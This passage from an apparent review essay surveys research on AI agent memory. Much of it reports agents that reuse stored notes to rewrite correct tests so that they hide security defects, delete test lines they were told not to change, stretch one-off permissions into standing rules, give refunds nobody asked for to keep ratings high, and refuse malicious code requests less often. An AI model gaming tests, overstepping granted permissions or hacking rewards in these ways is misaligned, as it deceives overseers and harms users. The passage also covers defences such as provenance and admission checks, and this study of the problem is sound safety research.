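| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% | 0.6% | 33.2% | 81.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% | 0.4% | 11.4% | 49.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% | 5.5% | 9.0% | 38.3% |
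| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5.0% |

With notes, newer models acted unsafely less often than older ones in both the Sonnet and Opus families. Fable 5, the strongest of the five models, did so in about one run in twenty, which is still several times its rate without memory.

Agents also stretched a stated priority beyond its original task. In another set of sessions, the user never mentioned confirmation but said "you should prioritize speed here." Despite the word "here", only 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied the priority to that task. Sonnet 4.6 then acted unsafely in 51% to 72% of runs. In one run, a user reported login trouble and passed on a suggested change, which the agent enabled without opening the configuration. The configuration would have shown that the change let people in without authentication whenever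 the identity service was slow. The 6 p.m. deadline in the release example could easily become a general preference for speed in the same way.

### Broad notes and broad readings

Liang and colleagues compared 599 permission notes with the instructions they were based on, using a five-level scale of how much each permitted. Level 0 is permission for one action on one occasion, and level 4 is general permission that extends to irreversible actions affecting other people. A model judged 93.0% of the notes broader than the instruction, by an average of 2.05 levels. The typical instruction was at level 1 and the typical note at level 3. Two other models gave ratings within one level of the first model's for at least 94% of notes, though this is a lenient test on a five-level scale.

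The breadth of a note was a poor guide to the harm it did. Notes at breadth level 2 or below led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of runs, compared with 86.0% for notes at level 4. GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes than the Claude models, and only 15% of its notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models. Its notes still raised its rate of unsafe actions on every set of tasks. Liang and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify a note as safe by reading it.

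This conclusion is fair for the notes that agents write now. It is less well supported for notes that state their limits in full, because a level 2 note is already broader than the typical instruction, and few notes in the audit were as narrow as the user's instruction.

Transcripts keep the original scope of a permission, so they show how much of the harm comes from reading memory. Transcripts alone still raised the unsafe rate to between 10% and 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In the 153 scenarios that concerned a single item, these two models acted unsafely 4 to 20 times as often with notes as with transcripts. This difference disappeared in the other 47, where the agent had to apply a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful. Sonnet 4.6's unsafe rate in those scenarios was about 83% with either kind of memory. The paper does not explain this. Perhaps the remembered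 permission and the assurance that the batch had been reviewed reinforced each other.

Models also carry requests about tone over into their judgments. After users asked for kindness during a painful time, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one in 55% of comparisons, up from 21%. After users complained that soft feedback had hurt them, Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. *Recalling Too Well*, a study of three commercial-style memory systems, found a similar gap between processed and raw memory. On science questions, models using these systems gave in to the user's mistaken beliefs two to four times as often as models given the plain chat history.

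### Repairing tests that were right

A software test runs code and compares its output with the expected output. If someone changes the code on purpose but not the test, the test is stale and should be updated. Liang and colleagues gave agents up to fifteen such repairs in a row, with ten as the main case. Each involved a small function copied from an outside supplier. The function was correct, the agent could not edit it, and the version history showed that the supplier had changed its behaviour deliberately. Nobody told the agent to change the test. The agent kept a running note of what it had learned.

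The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, so that the code was broken and the test was right. Each case contained a safeguard, such as an access check or a rule about how long to keep records. The agent again could not edit the code, and it received the same request, word for word, to look into a failing test and handle it however it thought was right. It should have left the test alone and reported the fault. The researchers counted a defect as masked if the final test no longer detected it.

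The table gives the share of runs in which agents masked the defect, and the rise in cheating on a second benchmark, ImpossibleBench.

| Model | Masked: no memory | Masked: transcript | Masked: note | Rise in ImpossibleBench cheating with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% | 4 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% | 16 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% | 19 points |
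| Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% | 45 points |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 1 point |

With notes, GPT-5.6 masked 96% of defects, up from 36%. Fable 5's rate was low partly because a safety filter ended 39% of its runs that had notes, and the researchers counted those runs as not masked. Excluding them, its rate is 8.7%.

One of the broken safeguards was a permission check that gave an unknown role administrator rights, including the right to delete. Agents masked this fault in 33 of the 60 runs with notes and in none of the 15 runs without memory. In 30 of those 33 runs, the rewritten test required that an unknown role be able to delete. Anyone who later fixed the check would see the test fail and might conclude that the fix was wrong.

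In 79% of masked tests, agents changed the expected value to match the faulty output, the same edit that had been correct in every earlier session. In most of the others, they changed the input so that the test no longer reached the fault. After ten repairs, no Claude agent deleted a test or an assertion, so a reviewer who looked only for missing tests would have found nothing wrong.

In a note, one Opus 4.7 agent treated the read-only file as the "source of truth" and advised changing the test to match it. The earlier repairs had been right because the supplier had changed the function on purpose, but the note left out that reason. The file was read-only in both settings, so being read-only did not show whether the code was correct. When the agent reached the permission check, it noticed what looked like a security bug but rewrote the test anyway, explaining that it had followed "our usual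 pattern".

Raw transcripts of the same ten repairs had less effect than the written lesson drawn from them, and little effect on any model except Sonnet 4.6. One might have expected agents to copy the recorded edits, given the experience-following that Xiong and colleagues measured.

After one session of legitimate repair, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 masked more than half of the defects. Opus 4.7 masked 10.5% after one session and 69.8% after five. More sessions did not always increase masking. Opus 4.8 masked 8.0% after five sessions, 41.2% after ten and 17.8% after fifteen. Each figure comes from 600 runs but only six notes, so the wording of one or two notes could change it substantially.

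ImpossibleBench alters the tests in real programming tasks to contradict the specification, so no honest solution can pass. It is a harder test because its instructions forbid agents to modify the tests and tell them to stop if they find a contradiction. Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without memory and 74% of runs with notes from repairing outdated tests. One Sonnet 5 agent followed the instructions at first. After two failed submissions, it checked its notes, counted ten earlier cases of the same kind, decided that the ban on changing tests was "boilerplate", and deleted the contradictory line. Without memory, Sonnet 5 kept that line in all six runs.

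Liang and colleagues stress that stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheated more with memory, but Fable 5's cheating rose only from 18% to 19%. These figures make Fable 5 look somewhat steadier than it is, because they count a run as honest if it reached the limit of 300 messages. Among runs that finished, its cheating rose from 22% to 34%. On the permission tasks, the newer models in each family were less affected, so a model's general ability does not predict how it will handle its own notes.

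All these experiments test what agents do when they have a note that does not cover their current task. They do not measure how often this happens in real use, because the researchers designed every later task to fall outside the note's scope. The harm was simulated, the histories were short, and five of the six models came from one company. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that passing interactions can become "silently authoritative" memory, but it also says that current findings do not establish how common the problem is.

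Loading the note automatically also matters, because a system that retrieves records by similarity might never bring up a note about deleting files during a payment task. Claude Code and similar tools load notes at the start of every session, much as the experiment did. Extra material in memory gave little reliable protection. When the file already held about 2,300 characters of unrelated information about the user, Sonnet 4.6's unsafe rate fell from 80.1% to 52.8% because it wrote fewer standing rules, but the ones it did write were as harmful as before.

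### Memory that grows over thousands of tasks

A working agent may carry months of records rather than one note. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary use makes such an agent less safe over time.

Plotting how an agent's violations accumulate over a long period reveals little about the effect of its memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tried this with an employee's mailbox from Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. The mailbox held 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001. Violations, such as leaking private information or making a commitment without authority, accumulated whether or not the agent had memory. A running total can never fall, and as the company approached collapse, more email arrived and its subjects became more sensitive.

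Their solution is to hold the test questions fixed and change only the memory:

1. Reset the agent and replay the first ℓ interactions to build its memory.
2. Freeze the memory so that the test cannot add to it.
3. Give the agent a fixed set of 40 test requests, called probes.
4. Give the same probes to the same model with no memory.
5. Repeat with a longer stretch of history, in steps of 200 interactions.

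A violation counts as memory-induced only if the response with memory is unsafe, the response without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to a retrieved record. The risk after ℓ interactions, q(ℓ), is the share of probes that produce such a violation. Because the probes never change, a rise in q(ℓ) cannot come from harder emails.

The team applied this to Enron mailboxes and to two invented offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 emails. They compared eight memory designs. The rate generally rose as history accumulated, faster in some designs than in others. In the invented offices, four designs that search widely through old records, including a plain store searched by meaning and a tree of summaries, reached roughly 30% to 50%. A short-term memory that holds only the most recent items stayed between about 10% and 20%. Rates on Enron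 were lower, around 5% to 15%, but the designs ranked in the same order. Shuffling the history changed the size of the effect for some designs, especially the tree, but did not remove the upward trend.

A wide search is more likely to find a record that matches the subject but belongs to another person or another time. In the paper's example, a diabetic patient asks about medication and the agent draws on another diabetic patient's records. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also blame summaries, which can merge separate facts into a claim that no source supports. One summary turned two severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000. The severance example is persuasive, but the wider pattern is less so. The plain store searched by meaning returns no summaries and still grew steeply. Another design, which the paper describes as a heavy user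 of summaries, scores only 0.15 out of 1 on the paper's scale.

Some of the violations directly involve permissions. A registrar's agent had a record of approving a graduation application for December 2023, with confirmation due within two business days. When a student later asked about graduating in May, the agent reused the December approval, saying everything was in order and promising confirmation within two business days. In another case, the agent repeated an earlier decision by telling a student that a course waiver was fully approved and that it had updated the records. A human reviewer found that the agent without memory had made the same unauthorized promise in response to what appears to be the same request, so memory does not fully explain that violation.

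The absolute rates may be too high. The team chose the 40 probes because at least one design had already failed on them in a pilot, and a random set of probes showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The judge, an older model (Claude Sonnet 3.5), was also too strict. In a reviewed sample, a human agreed with 81 of the 161 violations that the judge attributed to memory.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper limits. They argue that the judge's errors do not depend on how much memory the agent has, and so cannot create a trend. But the judge wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe responses written with memory and only 35 of 772 written without it, so a longer memory might also produce more false alarms. The Enron results are more reliable, since the judge and the human almost always agreed there.

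### An agent that runs its own unsafe notes

The second half of the study used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms on which an agent works inside the user's computer and keeps its memory in ordinary text files. In one scenario, a user asks for a script to check whether some services are working, and the agent saves a note on how to run the check. When the user asks for the check in a later session, the agent follows its note and exposes passwords or keys. The researchers had planted unique strings as credentials, so they could detect leaks without a judge by searching for those strings in the agent's answers, the files it wrote and its tool logs.

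The team kept the unsafe note the same for each of the 20 probes and varied only the amount of unrelated, routine developer work around it, from nothing to 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Exposure rose in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse fastest and Claude Opus 4.6 slowest. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% (two failures in 20 probes) on OpenClaw but reached 30% (six failures) on SecLaw. No agent in any condition pointed out that the workflow was unsafe.

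The paper offers two explanations. A long memory may draw the model's attention away from safety instructions, or a memory full of routine configuration work may make handling credentials look ordinary. The second would be closer to Vaughan's normalization of deviance. But the added material was both long and full of configurations, so the results fit either explanation. Repeating the experiment with the same amount of text on an unrelated subject would help distinguish them.

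### Keeping the condition, or checking for it

Liang and colleagues suggest training models to write notes that record the task, the occasion and who gave permission. Agents could also write fewer general lessons. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between keeping a raw record and rewriting it as a lesson, they mostly kept the record, and solved about twice as many puzzles as agents forced to rewrite. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "context collapse" for the loss of dates and source links when agents summarize logs. A link to the original session would at least let a later agent discover that a broadly worded permission was originally given for deleting one file. Such links would reduce the problem but not solve it, because agents often misapplied even whole transcripts.

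Other remedies check records when an agent retrieves them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved records and predicts a violation before the agent responds. It caught 97.0% of violations in the medical practice and 98.4% at the registrar, but it also raised many false alarms. Roughly 54% and 40% of its warnings were correct, judging by the reported F1 scores, which combine this share with the share of violations caught. The overstrict judge supplied the labels that the monitor had to predict. After a warning, the system could drop the suspect records, answer without memory or pass the request on for verification. The study did not measure how much harm these responses would prevent.

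Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, tested a stricter check that attaches three labels to every stored claim. The kind describes what the claim does, in the order description, attribute, preference, rule, permission. The authority is the strongest kind that its source is entitled to establish, so a web page can supply a description but never a permission. The scope names the people over whom the source has authority. A claim counts only at the lower of its kind and its authority:

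λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c))

When a request needs a permission, the system can use a claim only if the claim's λ reaches the required level and its scope covers the person concerned. The system applies this test before it ranks records by similarity, and checks levels again when the agent calls a tool. The agent can therefore use a web page's statement that somebody has approved a product to answer a question about the page, but not as the user's approval.

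With a version of GPT-5.6, the check cut the success rate of attacks on memory from 26.7% to 2.6%. The agent's recall of what users had explicitly asked it to keep also rose from 75.9% to 86.3%. A rival defence stopped about as many attacks, but the agent using it recalled only 9.6% of this information.

Li and colleagues designed the check to catch untrustworthy sources. It would probably let the note about benchmark results through, because the user did say there was no need to check. It gives a user's own words the highest authority and limits their scope by user but not by task. The later payment request comes from the same user, so the permission passes.

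Two other designs come closer to what the memory trap requires. In *ClawMMU* (2026), each record's scope lists the tasks and sessions that may use it. Anything an agent derives from several records may be used only in tasks and sessions that all of those records allow. Text the model writes counts only as evidence until the owner approves it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) matches a memory's authority to the risk of the action. Any exception applies only to the user, target, risk class and scope it was granted for, so permission to delete benchmark results could not authorize a payment run.

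Both need somebody to set the limits, and a user who has just told an agent to stop asking may not want to approve a note about it. Liang and colleagues propose asking only before a remembered preference permits an irreversible action. But deleting a scratch file is also irreversible, and in several of their chores the agent saw a warning that said so. A rule based on irreversibility alone would bring back the interruptions the user objected to, so it would also have to consider the stakes. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which documents an agent turning one person's working style into advice for a whole group, similarly recommends that systems check the type of task before using a personal memory.

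A permission may also need an end date or a way to withdraw it. A written contract term can weaken if one party repeatedly lets the other break it, and a permission in an agent's memory can similarly stay in force because nobody cancels it. *Always-On Agents* reviewed 435 works, of which 269 dealt with retrieving records, 72 dealt with authority, and only 27 offered any way to roll back a decision based on a stored record. Common benchmarks can also reward an agent for recalling a preference that the user has since withdrawn.

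Liang and colleagues recommend auditing a note, whatever its form, by what agents do with it. A team could adapt their experiment by loading each new note into a few simulated high-stakes tasks before storing it, running the same tasks without it, and rejecting the note if it makes the agent stop checking. This would require extra runs for every note, but it could reject a note whose advice had worked every time, which a test of success could not.

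## Shortcuts kept in memory and skill libraries because they worked

Most memory systems keep a run if there is evidence that it worked, such as a passed test, a satisfied user or a second model's opinion that the result is good. Excluding failed runs helped the agents that Xiong and colleagues studied, but this filter also lets in runs that skipped the security scan before a release. If skipping the scan makes a release more likely to succeed, the memory will gradually fill with runs that skipped it.

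### Three admission rules

Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, was an early model for skill libraries. It stored a program as a skill after checking that the program had completed its task (Sun, Deng and colleagues, *Skeptic*, 2026). This rule suited Minecraft, which has few procedures for an agent to violate.

*FlowEvo* (Ren, Yue and colleagues, 2026) has a more elaborate rule for turning an agent's successful runs into executable skills. Only a run that passes a verifier can supply a candidate skill. Later agents must be able to call the candidate with the right inputs, and it must pass any existing replay tests and contain no banned code imports or calls. A skill that fails any of these checks cannot run directly, but the system may still show a borderline one to an agent as background for planning.

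ASPIRE, a system in which agents write programs for robots, does not require success at all. A worker agent proposes a lesson, c, and a second agent, the verifier, tries to reproduce it from its description. Sun and colleagues write this rule as

admit(c) = [V(c) = sound]

where V(c) is the verifier's verdict. Their own system, Skeptic, adds a second condition:

admit(c) = [s(π, D) ≥ τ] and [V(c) = sound]

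Here π is the program the lesson came from, D is a set of practice starts, and s is the share of those starts from which the program completed its task. The main experiments used 15 practice starts and a threshold τ of 8/15, so the program had to succeed at least eight times.

None of these rules tests whether a run followed the approved procedure. FlowEvo comes closest, since somebody could add a skip flag to its list of banned calls. Written lessons usually get weaker checks than code, since a memory system can't run a paragraph of advice to see whether it works. In Li's survey, most code skills have a unit test or a trial run, but the checks on written heuristics and stored runs are mostly "indirect".

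### A service agent that learns to give refunds

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines what agents learn from records of success. In one example, a customer-service agent's memory links refunds with high ratings, so the agent starts offering refunds to customers who have not asked for one. Ratings stay high, but the business pays out money it does not owe. The paper calls this "deployment-time reward hacking", meaning that the agent exploits a pattern in its memory that goes with high scores but works against the people it is supposed to serve.

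To measure the effect, they wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of actions and feedback, and then a new request. In one medical case, the user had a gunshot wound, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models at the time, made unsafe choices in more than 60% of cases. Of the seven models tested, GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Without memory, no model made an unsafe choice.

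Because the researchers wrote these histories themselves, the rates measure how readily agents follow a misleading record of success, not how often they would accumulate one. In a second experiment, the team let an agent using an older Qwen model build up its memory over 100 simulated rounds of customer service, and tested it on ten queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. Storing one such run in memory may therefore be enough to change an agent's habits, although a single simulated history is weak evidence of how common this is. Models that trained on their own outputs in the same study declined gradually instead.

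Memory can also weaken an agent's refusals without containing any record of misconduct. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, SE-Agent, spend three rounds repairing real software bugs and distilling strategies from its runs. They then asked it for malicious code with those strategies in its context. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent did not refuse but the attack still failed.

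Repairing bugs breaks no rule, so a test for rule violations would probably have let these strategies into memory. The reason for the drop is unclear because the team compared the strategies with an empty memory, and any long block of coding advice might have had the same effect.

Selecting a workflow for its performance also reduced refusals. An automatic search tried 20 rounds of changes to the steps an agent followed when writing code, and the researchers kept the version that scored best on ordinary programming problems. That version generated three answers and then chose among them, which would have looked fine to a reviewer. The refusal rate on malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final step sometimes selected the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request could also be the most harmful one.

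Shao and colleagues told agents that their memories were for reference only and that they must decide independently. In the 40 cases, this reduced unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

### Tools written for one task and reused in another

A stored tool can carry a shortcut that did no harm when the agent wrote it. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive into a folder. Security mattered in the second task. For example, the new archive might contain a file whose path led outside the folder, and unpacking it carelessly could overwrite a system file.

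Averaged over eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The stored tool was flawed in 34.5% of cases. In the other 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent skipped a check that the new task required. A better rule for which tools to store could prevent only the first kind of failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all of these runs, including its own, so the comparison between models is less reliable than the overall result.

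Testing a tool only on its original task is not enough, as another case shows. An agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data, using a fixed list of fields such as name and phone number, which was all that task required. The agent later used the same tool on medical data, where age and postal code can also identify a patient, and the tool left both in place.

### How selection amplifies a deviation

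A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much the admission rule can matter. Suppose a share x of the runs in memory deviate from procedure. A new run copies a randomly chosen record 80% of the time. The rest of the time, the agent works out the task afresh, and 5% of these fresh runs deviate. The share of new runs that deviate is

p = 0.8x + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.8x + 0.01

If the store admits deviant runs at rate a and compliant runs at rate b, the deviant share of the newly admitted runs is

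x′ = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

The memory settles where x′ equals x. The table gives the result for three admission rules.

| Deviant runs admitted | Compliant runs admitted | Deviant share of memory | Deviant share of new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 60% | 56% | 45% |
| 30% | 60% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

If deviant and ordinary runs are equally likely to enter memory, copying keeps the deviant share at 5%, the rate at which agents deviate on their own. If deviant runs are one and a half times as likely to enter, their share eventually rises elevenfold, to about 55%. When each round of new runs replaces the old memory, the share passes one third after ten rounds. Agents that work without copying still deviate only 5% of the time, so testing an agent with an empty memory would not reveal the cause.

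While deviant runs are rare, copying and selection together multiply their share by about 0.8 × a/b each round. If deviant and compliant runs are admitted at the same rate, this factor is 0.8, and deviations would die out if fresh runs did not keep adding them. In the second row the factor is 1.2, so the deviant share grows each round. The third row is encouraging for anyone designing a check, because a rule that admits deviant runs half as often as compliant ones keeps them rare without catching them all.

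Real agents retrieve similar records rather than random ones, and they don't copy them at a fixed rate. The result also depends on deviant runs being more likely to pass, which is true in the release example only while the scanner is broken.

Choosing memories by outcome also discards runs in which an agent was right to hold back. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is mostly about attacks, but it argues more generally that selecting memories purely for task performance puts safety-critical ones at a disadvantage. The argument also applies to refunds. An agent that refuses an unreasonable request may get a poor rating, and a memory that keeps only well-rated runs will then leave out the refusal.

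### Successes that break the procedure

Several studies have measured how often successful runs break the rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-scored runs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. For a success to count, the agent also had to meet six conditions, including that its actions complied with the policy, its statements about the policy were accurate, and it had done what it told the customer it had done. The share of the benchmark's successes that failed at least one condition ranged from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3.

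GPT-5 judged the runs, but the researchers checked all 131 flagged airline runs by hand and confirmed about 94% of them. A bigger limitation is that the conditions for counting a run as corrupt cover more than broken procedure. Of GPT-5's errors in the airline runs, 35.1% were actions that broke policy and 29.7% were false statements about the policy. A run in which the agent misdescribed a refund rule but handled the booking correctly would count as corrupt, though it would not teach a later agent a forbidden shortcut.

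The results also show that testing only outcomes can favour the less compliant agent. In the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded 68% of the time and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61%. With the six conditions added, their rates fell to 16% and 27%. If the two models shared a memory that stored every success by the outcome test, Mistral would contribute more of the records, and about three quarters of its records would be flawed.

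In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used language models to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check its runs against them. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score on a later version of the benchmark, 48 broke at least one rule. Many violations were trivial. The most common one in the Claude runs was messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which the instructions prohibited. Others were serious, such as seven instances in which o4-mini changed an account without the required identity check.

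Agents often reach the right outcome through an invalid process, even when they have procedural guidance. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tested a system that steers an agent through the steps a policy requires. The agent reached the right outcome in 142 of 160 telecom support runs, but it did not follow a valid process in 52 of those 142.

Successful coding runs can be poor examples without breaking any rule. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) classed 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent retried blindly, skipped verification or worked in a confused order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models and depends on the researchers' choice of cut-off score. They point out that widely used collections of training runs select runs by whether the tests passed, so they would include Lucky Passes too.

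In some settings, however, success and compliance go together. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, found that 95% to 99% of successes on one airline benchmark were already compliant. On AgentDojo, where agents encounter planted instructions while they work, 71 of 570 successful runs contained an action that the policy check rejected. Violations were more common among failed runs, appearing in 29 of a set of 53 that Yu selected without looking at compliance. Admitting only successful runs would therefore make a memory built from these runs more compliant, as in the third row of the table. The effect of selecting runs by outcome depends on why agents deviate, because planted instructions tend to draw an agent away from its task, whereas a shortcut helps it finish.

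### When a faulty admission rule matters

FlowEvo provides the best evidence that a store can still work well with a poor admission rule. Ren and colleagues ran it on 134 simulated household tasks, where it succeeded 85.6% of the time. The rate fell by 1.5 points when they stopped requiring a run to succeed before it was stored, and by 1.7 points when they instead reversed 20% of the pass and fail labels at random. Neither difference was statistically significant.

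Ren and colleagues attribute this to a second check after admission. FlowEvo sometimes withholds a skill and compares the results with those of similar tasks in which the agent used it. It suppresses the skill if using it lowers the success rate by more than 10 percentage points. In one run, the system suppressed a skill for moving two objects because agents succeeded in 2 of 14 tasks with it and 1 of 3 without it. That decision was probably reasonable, but it rested on only three tasks without the skill, and if the one success had been a failure, the skill would have looked helpful.

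There are two reasons not to apply this result to workarounds. First, the random label errors affected all runs alike, whereas a workaround enters memory more often because it helps an agent succeed. Second, Ren and colleagues measured only success, so an agent using their comparison would keep the skip flag. Chen and colleagues make the general point, under the heading "Capability Evidence Is Not Safety Evidence", that an evaluation can show an update is safe only if it also measures safety.

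ASPIRE's loose rule did more visible harm to the robots that Sun and colleagues studied. A worker agent had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, and its program failed from all 15 practice starts. The worker concluded that a narrow, top-heavy bottle could not be placed there, and proposed this as a lesson. The verifier followed the description, failed too, and judged the lesson sound. On the next task in the same scene, which involved tomato sauce, the worker cited the lesson and its program failed all 50 final tests. The lesson was false, since another run of ASPIRE placed the dressing successfully 88% of the time and Skeptic did so every time.

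Skeptic's success requirement would have excluded the lesson because the program behind it never worked, so this case supports testing outcomes. Two agents failing in the same way does not show that a task is impossible. Across 60 tasks, adding the success requirement alone raised the final success rate from 70.1% to 81.3%. First attempts did worse with the requirement, succeeding 54.0% of the time compared with 61.3% without it, and the gain came after agents repeated the tasks they had done badly on.

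It is less clear how often false lessons spread through the library. Sun and colleagues report no such case in their audit, which is hard to reconcile with the bottle example. They did find three tasks that a coordinating agent closed because of a conclusion about a related task. In a separate test on seven tasks that the model had always failed, the researchers removed or rewrote every claim of impossibility in its library and told it to try three different strategies. It succeeded in 9 of 350 attempts. With a library written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, it succeeded in 342. The model evidently also lacked a working method, and the false claims were not its main obstacle on these tasks.

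The skip flag would pass both of Skeptic's conditions. It works on most releases, and a second agent could easily reproduce it.

### Other ways to decide what stays

A store can check the process as well as the result. Sharma and colleagues' tool took about nine model calls and 139 seconds per run and cost roughly $0.02, which is acceptable for a check that happens once, before a run enters memory. Deciding which violations matter is harder. Sharma and colleagues warn of "alert fatigue" if a system reports every lapse in style alongside a missed identity check. Rejecting every run with a violation would have excluded 48 of their 58 perfect runs.

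Judging a process is also more subjective than judging its outcome. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that automatic verifiers agreed less with people about the process than about the outcome in all three settings tested. Giving verifiers the full trajectory does not solve this by itself. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), the trajectory helped verifiers detect planted faults but cost substantially more, and two verifiers still did badly when an agent's claims contradicted the final state. A verifier that compared the agent's actions with that state caught 97% of the faulty runs and flagged only 2% of the clean ones.

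Fixed code can replace the judge where a policy is precise. Yu used a program that checks each action against rules derived from a written policy, so the same run always gets the same verdict. AgentDojo had no such policy, so Yu had to write one for each group of tasks. The program was also sometimes too strict. Of the 71 successful runs it flagged, 26 involved an action the user had requested.

Yu's training results suggest that a store should keep some rejected runs, clearly labelled. Training a model on its successes reduced the share of runs with violations from 37.2% to 30.8%, and limiting the examples to compliant successes lowered it only slightly more, to 28.8%. When Yu also used the violating runs as examples of what to avoid, the share fell to 10.3%, but success on travel tasks that required the agent to change something fell from 64.3% to zero.

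For the release example, a process check could be simple because a scan leaves an entry in the trajectory. The memory system could search for that entry and avoid storing a release without one as a normal example. It would need a model's judgment only for requirements that leave no such entry, such as that a refund be reasonable.

To re-test a skill after admission, the system must sometimes withhold it from ordinary work where it would help, and a rarely used skill may take months to produce enough comparisons. The comparison would catch a workaround only if it counted violations as well as successes. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool for security flaws and then having a model judge it again whenever an agent reuses it in a new context. They did not test this, but it would address both kinds of failure in their tool experiment.

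Both kinds of check work better if the store records where each skill came from and how it has performed. FlowEvo records each skill's source task, any limits on its reuse, and evidence that it has done harm. It can then demote a doubtful skill in stages, first barring agents from running it directly and later hiding it from them while keeping a copy for diagnosis. Skeptic links each lesson to the program and test results behind it. A separate service calculates the success rate and updates the library. Agents can only read the library, so none can admit its own lesson to it.

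This record-keeping takes fewer resources than running more tests, but it helps only if the records include the right facts. A skill that contains the skip flag could have a known source, a long list of successes and no evidence of harm. If its record also included the fact that the original run skipped a required scan because the scanner was broken, the system could demote the skill as soon as somebody repaired the scanner.

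## Records of what was done, read as rules about what to do

Ten logged releases without a scan show a later agent what other agents usually do, but not what the team requires. People can confuse the two as well. Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona forbids visitors to take its fossilized wood, and for years its signs warned that thieves took 14 tons a year. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) suspected in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* that such warnings encouraged theft by making it look common.

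Over five weeks, the researchers placed 20 marked pieces of wood along each of three paths, put one of four signs at the entrance, and counted the missing pieces after two hours. Then they changed the sign and started again. In all, 2,655 visitors took part without knowing it.

| Message on the sign | Picture | Pieces placed | Share stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park" | One thief, with a red bar across his hand | 300 | 1.67% |
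| "Please leave petrified wood in the park" | One visitor photographing wood | 300 | 5.33% |
| Most past visitors left the wood | Three visitors admiring wood | 300 | 5.00% |
| Many past visitors removed wood | Three visitors taking wood | 240 | 7.92% |

The sign about many past thieves, which resembled the park's own, had the highest theft rate, and the direct request not to take wood had the lowest. These rates correspond to only 19 and 5 stolen pieces, and the difference between the two signs about past visitors was not statistically significant. The signs also differed in their pictures as well as their wording.

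The experiment had no condition without a sign, so it can't show that the worst sign increased theft. In *The Contribution of the Social Sciences to the Energy Challenge*, Cialdini (2007) nevertheless told a congressional subcommittee that visitors who passed a sign showing three thieves became more than twice as likely to steal "than before". The 2006 paper reports no earlier theft rate. Another field experiment at the park, *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park*, found a theft rate of 2.1% in its control condition, but the two studies are too different to use that figure as the missing baseline.

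The park kept its signs after the experiment because visitors had told rangers that the warning would make them less likely to steal. Park staff later tracked down 200 photographs dating back to the 1880s and took new ones from the same spots. Visitors had barely disturbed the wood, the Arizona radio station KNAU (2018) reported, and the park took down the signs about rampant theft. Smithsonian magazine's *Protecting Arizona's Petrified Forest Can Be as Easy as Taking a Hike* reports that some of the "missing" wood may have been under paved walkways. CBS News' *On The Trail* reports that the park now thanks visitors for "doing the right thing".

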